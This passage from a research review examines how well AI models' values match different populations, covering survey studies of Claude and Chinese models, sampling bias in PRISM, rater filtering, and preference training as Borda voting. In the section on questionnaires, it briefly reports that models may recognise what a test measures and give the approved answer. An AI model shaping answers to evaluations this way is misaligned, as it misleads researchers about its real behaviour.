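Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds", but the study compares one respondent with population averages, and a person can fall outside the range of those averages without being unusual. On the question about drug addicts, country averages range from 1.01 to 1.64, and since each person must answer 1 or 2, everyone falls outside that range. In a country that averages 9.02 on homosexuality, at least half the people must have answered 9 or 10. Claude's individual answers are fairly common in some countries. It is more unusual for one respondent to take the most liberal position on nearly everything,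 as Claude did on all eight questions about neighbours and on every question about women's abilities.

Pourdavood then rewrote each question as a request for advice. The question about homosexuality became a message from a parent from a traditional family, asking what to do now that their 19-year-old son has come out as gay. Pourdavood sent each request once without a location and then 12 more times, opening with "I'm writing to you from" and a country such as Sweden, Japan, Nigeria or Bangladesh. A second copy of Claude read each reply and estimated where its advice would fall on the survey's scale. A human coder rated 40 of the replies and almost always agreed with Claude's estimates.

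Naming any of the 12 countries had no detectable overall effect on Claude's positions. In three-quarters of the individual comparisons, the estimate of Claude's position didn't change. In the rest, it moved towards the named country's real average 60% of the time, so Claude responded slightly to the location. Claude presented several views while leaning towards one in 61% of replies, and left the matter to the user's own values or culture in only 3.5%. On gender and family, it gave a plain recommendation 80% of the time.

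The study probably overstates how far Claude is from most countries, because Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree most. Claude and Libya might well agree on whether family is important. Claude can also infer little from one sentence about a user's location, and a user who described her family's expectations might get different advice.

The study also cannot show that the constitution caused the pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet (a correlation of 0.956), but the two models share much of their other training as well as the constitution. Anthropic adopted a new constitution in January 2026, after releasing both models, so later versions of Claude may answer differently.

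### Newer models

The Western lean also appeared in a wider test. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied Tao and colleagues' method to 12 models, including four from Chinese developers and one trained for Arabic speakers. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in the half nearer self-expression. The Arabic model could not be placed because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

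However, the models' exact positions on the map were unreliable. Nguyen and Ahmad reworded the instructions 30 ways, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Changing the tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between countries. For 42% of model-question pairs, rewording and chance together produced more variation than there was between models. This is a strong objection to ranking one model as more Western than another, but a weaker objection to the finding that they all lean the same way, because similar models differ little by definition.

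Claude's answers may be less stable than they appear when the same question is repeated. Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4 each of 47 questions five times in the same wording, and it gave identical answers on 40 of them. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about homosexuality, 25 of 29 rewordings produced a different answer from the original.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model information about the user brings its answers closer to those of the user's country. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, covering seven languages and 13 countries, including Egypt, India, Kenya and Morocco. The table shows how much closer each model came to the country's answers than at baseline, when it received the plain question in English. Closeness is measured with a distance like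 the one above, and the baseline distances were between 0.31 and 0.37.

| Model | Question in the country's language | Told the user's country | Asked to predict how someone there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

Writing in their own language hardly helps users get answers closer to their compatriots' views, and for three of the four models it made the match slightly worse. Stating their country changed the models' answers noticeably, but often not toward those views. Three of the models did clearly better when asked to predict other people's answers, so part of the problem is that the models contain relevant information that their usual answers don't reflect. The gains were largest on religion and gender roles,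 and the models still did poorly on trust in institutions and on democracy.

### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

If models lean toward American values because American companies build them, Chinese models should lean that way less. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about moral intuitions and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, abortion and hitting children can be justified. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

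All 20 models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned towards the Americans slightly less than the American models did, but this difference was only about a tenth the size of the lean. Asking in Chinese or telling the model it was Chinese also reduced the lean only a little. Like the American respondents, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

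The moral intuitions questionnaire is weaker evidence because even the average of the Chinese participants' answers was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. The World Values Survey questions don't have this problem, but several models, including two Chinese ones, refused to answer some of them and were left out of the main comparison.

Haslett and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers rely on the same largely English web text as American ones, may train on the output of American models, and use similar methods to make models harmless. These explanations are plausible but hard to check, because the companies keep their training data secret.

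Not every study agrees. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's dimensions, which measure traits of national culture such as how readily people accept hierarchy. Alibaba's Qwen closely matched China on every dimension. DeepSeek's model scored about as low as the American models on acceptance of hierarchy, and had the highest indulgence score of any model tested. Yet in Nguyen and Ahmad's test, three Qwen models fell in the self-expression half of the map, so results for a single company can depend on the test and the model version.

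On politics, Chinese models differ from American ones. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of open-ended questions about China to recent models, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Many of the Chinese models often endorsed the Chinese government's official positions, and most rarely refused to answer. There were exceptions. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and cited the United Nations.

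Language mattered more here than in the studies of personal values. Most models, American ones included, gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling some models that a company in mainland China was using them had a similar effect. But *Clash of Languages* (2026), which compared what models treat as politically neutral in 16 languages and on 14 topics, found that the difference between two languages could shrink or reverse from one topic to the next.

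A Chinese model may therefore repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan but give answers about divorce that are closer to an American's than to those of most people in China. Haslett and colleagues tested older models than Ozerov did, so newer ones may have moved closer to Chinese opinion on personal morality. Agreement with the Chinese government would not be evidence of such a shift.

### Do survey answers predict behaviour in conversation?

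A model's rating of divorce on a scale from 1 to 10 may be a poor guide to the advice it gives someone who asks whether to leave her husband. People ask chatbots for that kind of advice but rarely for ratings.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with their likely replies to real questions. They gave each model two standard questionnaires that rank ten basic values, such as security, achievement and tradition. For each of 104 questions that people had put to chatbots or advice columns, they also calculated how likely the model was to write each of five replies that earlier research had linked to particular values. The two questionnaires produced similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between either questionnaire and the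 model's likely replies was only about 0.3.

Questionnaires are not useless in general, since human participants' answers did help predict which replies they identified with. Song and colleagues think that a model can tell what a questionnaire is measuring and give the socially approved answer, while an ordinary question from a user contains fewer clues. Telling a model to play a person from a certain group also shifted its questionnaire answers in realistic ways, but its likely replies did not shift to match. So even if a model can answer a questionnaire as a Kenyan would, researchers should not assume it would give people the advice a Kenyan would.

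*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated only weakly with what they did (between 0.04 and 0.22). *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether a model's match with a culture is stable, whether a match on a few issues predicts a match on others, and whether instructions can reliably change the match. It found serious problems with survey-based methods.

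Forcing a model to choose an option may distort the result, though researchers disagree about how. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes one team that corrected for models' tendency to favour certain option labels and found that the choices then looked close to random. Another team found that cultural patterns grew stronger once models could answer freely. In Ozerov's tests, forcing a yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and models more often reasoned about what answer the tester expected. The test of 20 models in *GYROval* is somewhat reassuring because the models stayed in much the same order, even though scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale when the role or topic changed.

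These objections weaken the survey evidence but don't refute it. Song and colleagues compared the order of values within each model, not models with countries, so their work doesn't show that chatbots become less Western in conversation. Pourdavood's requests for advice are closer to ordinary use, and Claude's answers took much the same positions wherever the user said she was. But Pourdavood calculated the resemblance to Germany from the direct questions alone, so it doesn't show that Claude advises people as a German would. These objections don't apply to the dialect results, which measure how well a model understands people rather than what opinions it states.

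### Does resembling a population amount to representing it?

A German is more likely than a Libyan to like current models' answers, but the models represent Germans no more than Libyans in the sense that a lawyer represents a client. A lawyer can represent a client whose opinions she dislikes because he hired her and can dismiss her. Sharing all his opinions would not give a stranger the right to sign a contract for him. By contrast with the lawyer's client, Germans did not choose Claude's values and cannot vote them out.

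Matching a population's values more closely wouldn't always serve its people better either. Suppose 70% of a country's people think divorce is wrong, and a model there tells every user that it is. The model would resemble the majority, but a woman who wants to leave a violent husband would get the majority's opinion when she needs help. Pourdavood presents a choice between giving everyone the same guidance, as universalists want, and taking account of a user's circumstances, as pluralists want. But a model can take account of circumstances without adopting the local majority's values. It could advise the parent in Nigeria to support his gay son and also warn him that the son may face violence or arrest.

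Recent models can estimate fairly well what people in different countries think. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how people in 40 named countries would answer ten survey questions. On a version of the Inglehart–Welzel map, the estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from the countries' real positions. A typical country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so the models could clearly tell countries apart. The estimates were most accurate for Iran and least accurate for Thailand. They were often several years out of date, and three of the four models overestimated how much countries value self-expression.

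The models did much worse when they had to describe "a population of adults" with no country named. Their answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the average country, further than if they had picked the centre of the map. The models can describe differences between countries, but their default description of an adult does not match the average of the world's adults.

Springer Nature Communities' *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes a standing test, based on the World Values Survey, that governments could use to check whether an AI system matches their country's values. If the test showed that a widely used product departs from what most of its users believe, regulators could ask the company to justify the difference. Using the test as a target would be riskier, because a company could train its model to give the expected survey answers and leave its advice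 unchanged. Regulators would also have to decide whether a country's values are the ones its people report or the ones its government endorses.

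## How does the choice of participants change the result?

If a developer wants a system to follow what most people think, the choice of whom to ask can reverse the answer. Suppose the world consisted of a rich country with 15% of the population and a poor country with 85%, and the developer asked whether a chatbot should encourage people to consult their parents before they marry. If 30% of people in the rich country and 65% in the poor country said yes, support in the whole population would be 0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 65, or about 60%, but a survey of only the rich country would put it at 30%.

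The developer asks 1,000 people the question online, and 800 of them turn out to live in the rich country. Support is now 0.80 × 30 + 0.20 × 65, or 37%. Everyone answered honestly, but the clear majority has switched from in favour to against.

### Weighting

Survey researchers usually correct such a sample by weighting, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. People in the rich country get a weight of 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.1875 and people in the poor country get 0.85 / 0.20 = 4.25, which brings the result back to 60%.

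The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 200 people in the poor country. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (800 × 0.1875² + 200 × 4.25²), or about 275. The developer paid for 1,000 answers but got the precision of about 275, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points instead of 3. Recruiting 150 people in the rich country and 850 in the poor one would have avoided this loss of precision.

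Weighting also assumes that the 200 people in the poor country resemble the rest of its population. Suppose they are all English-speaking graduates, and only 40% of them say yes. The weighted result is then 0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 40, or 38.5%.

| Whom the developer counts | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole population | 60% |
| 1,000 people, 80% of them in the rich country | 37% |
| The same people, weighted | 60% |
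| Weighted, but everyone from the poor country is an English-speaking graduate | 38.5% |

A bigger sample from the same pool wouldn't correct the bias. With 100,000 people, the margin of error would fall below one point, but the result would still be 21 points too low. Weighting by education as well as country might help, but only if the sample included some people from the poor country who hadn't been to university.

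### Who never gets asked

Real samples lose people in much the same way. To contribute to a typical online dataset, a person needs to have internet access, belong to the right platform, know the right language, have a reason to take part, and give answers that pass the researchers' checks.

According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 6.3 billion people now use the internet, or 76% of the world's population, and 2 billion do not. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, according to a summary of the same ITU report by 王 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*. The low-income group includes only the poorest countries, so these figures don't describe India or Kenya. Worldwide, 82% of people in towns and cities are online, compared with 63% in rural areas, and 79% of men are online, compared with 74% of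 women.

How much this matters depends on how many people are missing and how different they are. If m is the share of a country's people who are offline, the error in a survey of everyone online is

error = m × (support among people online − support among people offline)

Suppose support for a policy differs by 10 percentage points between people who are online and people who are offline. In a low-income country, where 68% of people are offline, an online survey would miss the national figure by 6.8 points. In a rich country, where about 7% are offline, it would miss by 0.7. The same method can therefore work well in Germany and badly in Malawi, even if the two groups differ equally in both countries.

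Better mobile coverage alone would not solve the problem. About 97% of people already live within range of at least a 3G signal, so at least seven out of eight offline people could get one. Cost, limited skills and lack of interest probably keep more people offline than poor coverage does. Researchers can reach some offline people by phone or in person, but this costs more.

The next filter is the sampling frame, the list or platform from which researchers draw participants. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, describes its frame in unusual detail. In late 2023, the PRISM team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They wanted people who spoke fluent English and lived in the country where they were born. Prolific had about 100,600 such members, nearly 70% of them in the United States or the United Kingdom. Africa had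 6,584, all in South Africa, and Asia had 32, not counting Israel.

Quotas, which the PRISM team used, can reduce the influence of an over-represented country. But neither quotas nor weights can represent a country with no participants, because there are no responses to select or weight.

A language requirement further narrows the pool within each country. In a country where few people speak English, those who do are more likely to have stayed in school, live in a city or work with foreigners. The PRISM team combined this requirement with a rule excluding people who lived outside their country of birth. Prolific had 196 fluent English speakers in the Asian countries where the team recruited, but 164 of them were born elsewhere. The rule was sensible, because an American teacher in Tokyo is a poor source of Japanese opinion, but it left only 32 people across those countries.

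Studies also include only people who want to take part. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That was less than the British minimum wage at the time but several times South Africa's, so the same offer probably attracted different kinds of people in the two countries. Over half the participants had a degree, and 84% had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product. People who distrust chatbots have a reason to skip a study about them, and if they do, their distrust is missing from the data.

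Finally, researchers discard work that looks careless. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the United States and Germany through Prolific for an experiment on training models, accepting only members with an approval rating above 95%. They then removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes, or answering in suspicious patterns, such as giving the same rating to every quality of a response.

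Most of these people probably were careless. But someone with firm, simple views might also give the same rating throughout. An approval rating reflects how earlier clients judged a person's work, so a newcomer who misread one of her first ten tasks would not have qualified.

These filters tend to remove the same kinds of people. A young farmer who is offline is also less likely to speak English or hold a degree. Weighting by age and sex can't make up for his absence, because it counts other young men in the sample more heavily, and they may live very differently.

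### What PRISM collected

PRISM is still a big improvement on the preference datasets that came before it. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, and other researchers can trace each rating to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it. Paying the participants cost only about £15,000.

Participants first described themselves, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave, in answers that other researchers have since reanalysed. Then 1,396 of them talked to language models. The team asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something people around them disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The conversation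 then continued with the highest-scoring model. In total, participants held 8,011 conversations and rated 68,371 responses from 21 models.

PRISM participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so one who thought a blunt answer about religion was disrespectful could give it a low score. OpenAI did nearly the opposite with InstructGPT's labellers, whom it tested for agreement with its own researchers.

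PRISM is less global than its participants' 75 countries of birth suggest. By the team's count, roughly 60 participants were born in poorer countries, and only two lived in one when they took part (one in Tanzania and one in Lesotho). The largest group was the 19 from Nigeria, all of whom lived abroad. Prolific had no suitable members in poorer countries, so nearly all the participants from those countries were emigrants. A rule against emigrants should have kept them out, but their Prolific profiles were probably out of date.

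The sample is similarly unbalanced by religion. Half the participants said they were not religious, 31 were Muslim and five were Hindu, although Muslims and Hindus together make up about two-fifths of the world's population. Weighting could make those five Hindus represent more than a billion people, but the result would be unreliable.

The team tried to recruit representative samples, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, only in the United States and the United Kingdom. Two cyberattacks interrupted participants, and when Prolific could not fill some places, it gave them to other groups. To improve the match, the team discarded people from over-represented groups, which left 243 in the British sample and 230 in the American one. Some groups were still off by about seven percentage points. The British sample had too few people over 65, and the American one had too many white people.

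Like weighting, discarding people makes the sample look more like the country but leaves less information, so the estimate becomes less precise. It also does not correct for characteristics the team did not match, such as education and politics.

### How participants changed the ranking of models

The participants' backgrounds affected what they talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more often than people born in any other region. The topics affected which models did well. One open model, zephyr-7b, scored highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. People who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, still gave different ratings, so topics did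 not explain all of the disagreement.

Rankings also varied by region. Compared with their overall positions, mistral-7b rose seven places among people born in Africa, and a small Llama model fell seven places among people born in Asia. I wouldn't read much into these changes. PRISM had 118 participants born in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa, and only 60 born in Asia. When the team repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top ten models changed so much that nearly any of them could rank highly. With only 60 participants, a seven-place change could easily happen by chance.

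OpenAI's GPT models ranked clearly lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. The two platforms have different participants, but Arena's visitors also ask more about coding and other practical tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the participants.

### Letting a small group choose for everyone

The PRISM team used a simulation to test how the choice of participants affects other people. They drew a small panel from the American participants and found the model that the panel had rated highest on average. They then used existing ratings to check how well that model would suit the rest of the population if it were the only one available. They repeated this many times with different panels, and did the same for the United Kingdom.

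Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample. Others had 100 people from a single group (men, white people, or people aged 45 and over). The team measured each population's satisfaction by the average rating people gave the chosen model and by how often they had preferred it when it was among the models they saw.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. Much of this is due to sampling error. If 60% of people prefer model A to model B, a random panel of 11 will choose A by majority vote about 75% of the time, while a panel of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. But a larger panel only helps if it is drawn from the population it is meant to represent. If only 40% of the group it is drawn from prefer A, increasing the panel from 11 to 101 reduces the chance of choosing A from about 25% to 2%.

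Panels limited to one group tended to choose models that suited people outside it less well. A panel of men, for instance, did worse for the American population as a whole than a mixed panel of the same size. All-white panels appeared to do slightly better than mixed panels for the whole American population but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that an all-white panel was an improvement.

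Even a perfectly representative panel would disappoint many people if it could choose only one model. When Americans compared the most popular model's answer with those of three other models, they preferred it 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half. That share would be lower if they chose among all 21 models.

One limit of the experiment is that its panels chose between finished models, whereas developers use feedback to train new ones. It also included only a few hundred people in each country. The people on each panel belonged to the population that judged its choice, which probably made the larger panels look better than they should. The team could not tell whether groups chose differently because they wanted different things from the same conversation or because they had different conversations. The most important limit for this question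 is that the experiment covered only the United States and the United Kingdom. If men and women in one rich country can choose differently, Americans and Bangladeshis may well differ more, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Training models on different groups' feedback

Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of different groups. They showed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany responses to questions about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, and many were offensive. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (how well the model recognised and considered the user's feelings).

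Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating and not the gap between average scores. People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among men and also among women. Knowing that a rater is a woman therefore helps fairly little in predicting how she will rate a particular response.

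The team then trained two copies of each of seven open models, one on one group's feedback and the other on the contrasting group's. Both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored what the trained models wrote.

| Groups supplying the feedback | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher with liberals' feedback |
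| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher with white participants' feedback |
| Women and men | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower with women's feedback |

The differences, which are in percentage points, are unlikely to be due to chance. They show that a model can learn a group's standards from fairly little feedback. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

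The group differences were also small compared with the effect of training on anyone's feedback. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's feedback. The team's handling of disagreement also mattered more than which group gave the ratings. When they replaced the individual ratings of each response with the majority's view, toxicity fell by only 16 points. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from keeping minority ratings than from changing who does the rating, at least among Americans and Germans.

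GPT-4o-mini scored the models for emotional awareness, and its scores may match some groups' standards more than others', so they don't show that white or liberal raters produce better models. Human experts agreed with the scores 85% of the time, but experts have their own standards too, so their agreement doesn't settle the question. A model trained on Black participants' feedback might seem more emotionally aware to Black users. To find out, the team would have had to ask the groups that supplied the feedback to judge the finished models.

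The experiment shows that the source of feedback can change a model's behaviour, which can't be shown by comparing finished models with national surveys. But the experiment covered one subject and two rich countries, so it gives little idea of how much training on feedback from rural Pakistan would change a model.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Deciding whose answers to discard during quality checks can change the result as much as deciding whom to recruit. These checks come last, when a developer may think it has already settled whose values to include.

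Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who contradicted themselves in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

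Some of the contradictions were extreme. One PRISM participant saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. Smaller differences are less worrying. PRISM participants moved a slider without seeing a number, so a difference of 15 points may just mean that they put it in a slightly different place.

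The researchers argue that many such ratings don't express a preference. People with no opinion often give an answer anyway because they were asked. If so, a developer who treats every disagreement as a difference in values will sometimes represent views that nobody holds.

They then tested what happens when a developer removes the less consistent raters from PluriHarms. For each request, they repeatedly drew panels of five people, either from all raters or from only the more consistent half, and counted the request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

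That headline figure needs some care. In their more detailed account, the researchers give counts instead: 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Each test removed half the raters rather than a few obviously careless ones. With only five people on each panel, the verdict on a request that divides opinion evenly can also change easily.

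The more consistent raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were only random error, removing it should make the verdicts clearer but not stricter. A developer who filtered out the less consistent raters would get a system that refuses more requests, and might describe this as an improvement in data quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat the stricter raters' answers as more likely to be genuine, but the filter for inconsistency may have removed some of the people who were judging each case most carefully. In this part of the study, they sorted requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme relative to how much they varied across random sets of requests. They did not compare repeated answers to the same question. Someone who thinks privacy requests range from innocent to appalling will therefore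 look inconsistent, because their ratings are widely spread, while someone who condemns every privacy request will look consistent.

Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and politics hardly predicted which raters were inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore probably not exclude a particular demographic group, at least among people like those in these datasets. But a developer who removed them could still end up with a stricter standard while keeping the same mix of men and women, or of liberals and conservatives, so comparing the sample with the census would not reveal the change.

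A fairer check would be to ask people some of the same questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate this would add about $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. It would identify people who rate the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another, without penalising those who see a difference between two requests that a researcher has grouped together.

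## How do the questions and the counting rule change the result?

A developer could recruit a perfectly representative sample of humanity and still build a system that reflects few of their values. Participants can choose only among the responses they are shown, they may mean different things by the same word, and the developer has to use some rule to combine their answers.

### Responses that are too alike

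Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a developer shows labellers four secular replies, the developer will learn which of the four they like best, but not that some of them wanted a religious one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and tests how common the problem is. The team, mostly researchers at Meta, prepared 60 everyday requests, such as travel questions and help with writing. For most requests, the team chose three replies that differed on one of the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map, one from each end and one balanced. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 requests,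 each person picked a favourite from the three replies and an ordinary reply by Meta's Llama model. The team also had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and used GPT-4o to place their replies on the same scales.

People's scores varied widely on both scales in all five countries. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores fell toward the secular and self-expression ends of the scales. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

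Some of the spread among people is probably noise. About 42 of the 60 requests concerned these two scales, so a typical person answered around seven on each. If people had picked among the three prepared replies at random, their scores would have averaged 50 out of 100, with each person's score typically about 15 points above or below that. Each model's score averaged more replies, which makes the models look more alike. But noise can't explain why all 21 models leaned in the same direction.

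This matters for preference data because developers usually have models write the responses that labellers compare. When a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included one that emphasised survival values. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

Zhang and colleagues increased the variety of replies by asking one model to write all four together and telling it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival reply to 53%. The instruction didn't name these values, so the models could evidently express them but rarely did so by default.

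The team then tested whether models could learn more from varied replies. They took opening messages from PRISM and had GPT-4o act as a labeller who always preferred one kind of reply, such as the more traditional one. Models trained on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, hardly learned the preference. GPT-4o judged them more traditional than the untrained version only about half the time. With deliberately dissimilar replies from a single model, the figure rose to around 70–90%. Because GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, the experiment shows that varied replies make a preference easier to learn, but not that real people would like the trained models better.

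Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

A model still determines what counts as "diverse values" under this method. A model trained on little writing by Bangladeshi villagers may produce an American's idea of a traditional reply, and villagers who choose it may only be choosing the least foreign option. Of the five countries in the dataset, only Brazil and India are outside the rich West, and none is in Africa.

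### One word, several meanings

Open-ended questions avoid limiting people to a narrow set of options. PRISM's participants described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by warmth or helpfulness (about 23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%). The average answer was only 40 words long, so these figures show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

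People who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Most wrote only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Others wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, or to rely on reputable sources and expert consensus. A smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Some wanted the AI to state unpopular claims without "political correctness", and this could easily conflict with expert consensus. Many also wanted the AI to admit when it was unsure.

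Suppose two labellers who both value truthfulness compare answers about whether a vaccine is safe. One picks the answer that states the medical consensus, and the other picks the one that gives critics equal space. The preference data will show that they disagreed but not why. Telling both labellers to choose the more truthful answer wouldn't help, because each thinks they already have.

Even one person can apply a word in two ways. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a PRISM reply that avoided judging whether Kanye West was a good role model. The reply received scores of 87 and 54, and they suggest it could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive.

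People disagreed more openly about how human an AI should seem. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted a humanlike AI, 33% did not, and 10% had mixed feelings. Some wanted to feel that they were talking to a real person, while one called the idea "very creepy". People also disagreed about safety restrictions. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% supported them and 23% opposed them.

Many people also attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asked for it, or different behaviour with children. People can't express such conditions by choosing between two responses. But the survey had invited them to describe how the AI should adapt to different situations, so they may have mentioned conditions more often than they would have unprompted.

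The exact percentages depend on how the researchers read the answers. One researcher sorted the whole set and another independently sorted a tenth of it. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another reader could easily have got somewhat different numbers. Even without precise percentages, "cite experts" and "ignore political correctness" are clearly different instructions.

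People can also reward something different from what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of PRISM's conversations and found 12 responses that contained factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases, the participant picked the response with the most mistakes. A model trained on those picks would learn to make errors even if the participant wanted the truth.

### Preference training as an election

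A developer who offers varied responses and understands why people chose as they did still needs a rule for combining their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary preference training ranks responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last.

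The same ranking comes from asking how often each candidate wins when paired with the others:

Borda score of A = average, over the other responses B, of the share of people who prefer A to B

A reward model fits the data best when its predicted average win rate for each response matches the actual rate. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores must follow the Borda order.

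Suppose a grieving user could receive one of three replies. X gives practical advice, Y gives the same advice and mentions faith as a possible comfort, and Z is a prayer. A secular fraction p of the population ranks them X, Y, Z from best to worst. Everyone else is religious and ranks them Y, Z, X.

A share p of people prefer X to each of the other replies, so X's score is p. The remaining 1 − p prefer Y to X, and everyone prefers Y to Z, so Y's score is the average of 1 − p and 1, which is 1 − p/2. X therefore wins when p is greater than 1 − p/2, which is true when p is greater than two-thirds.

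If 60% of people are secular, Y wins by 70% to 60%, even though a majority would choose X over either of the others. If 80% are secular, X wins by 80% to 60%, and the religious 20% get their last choice. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable responses, which critics say can reward blandness.

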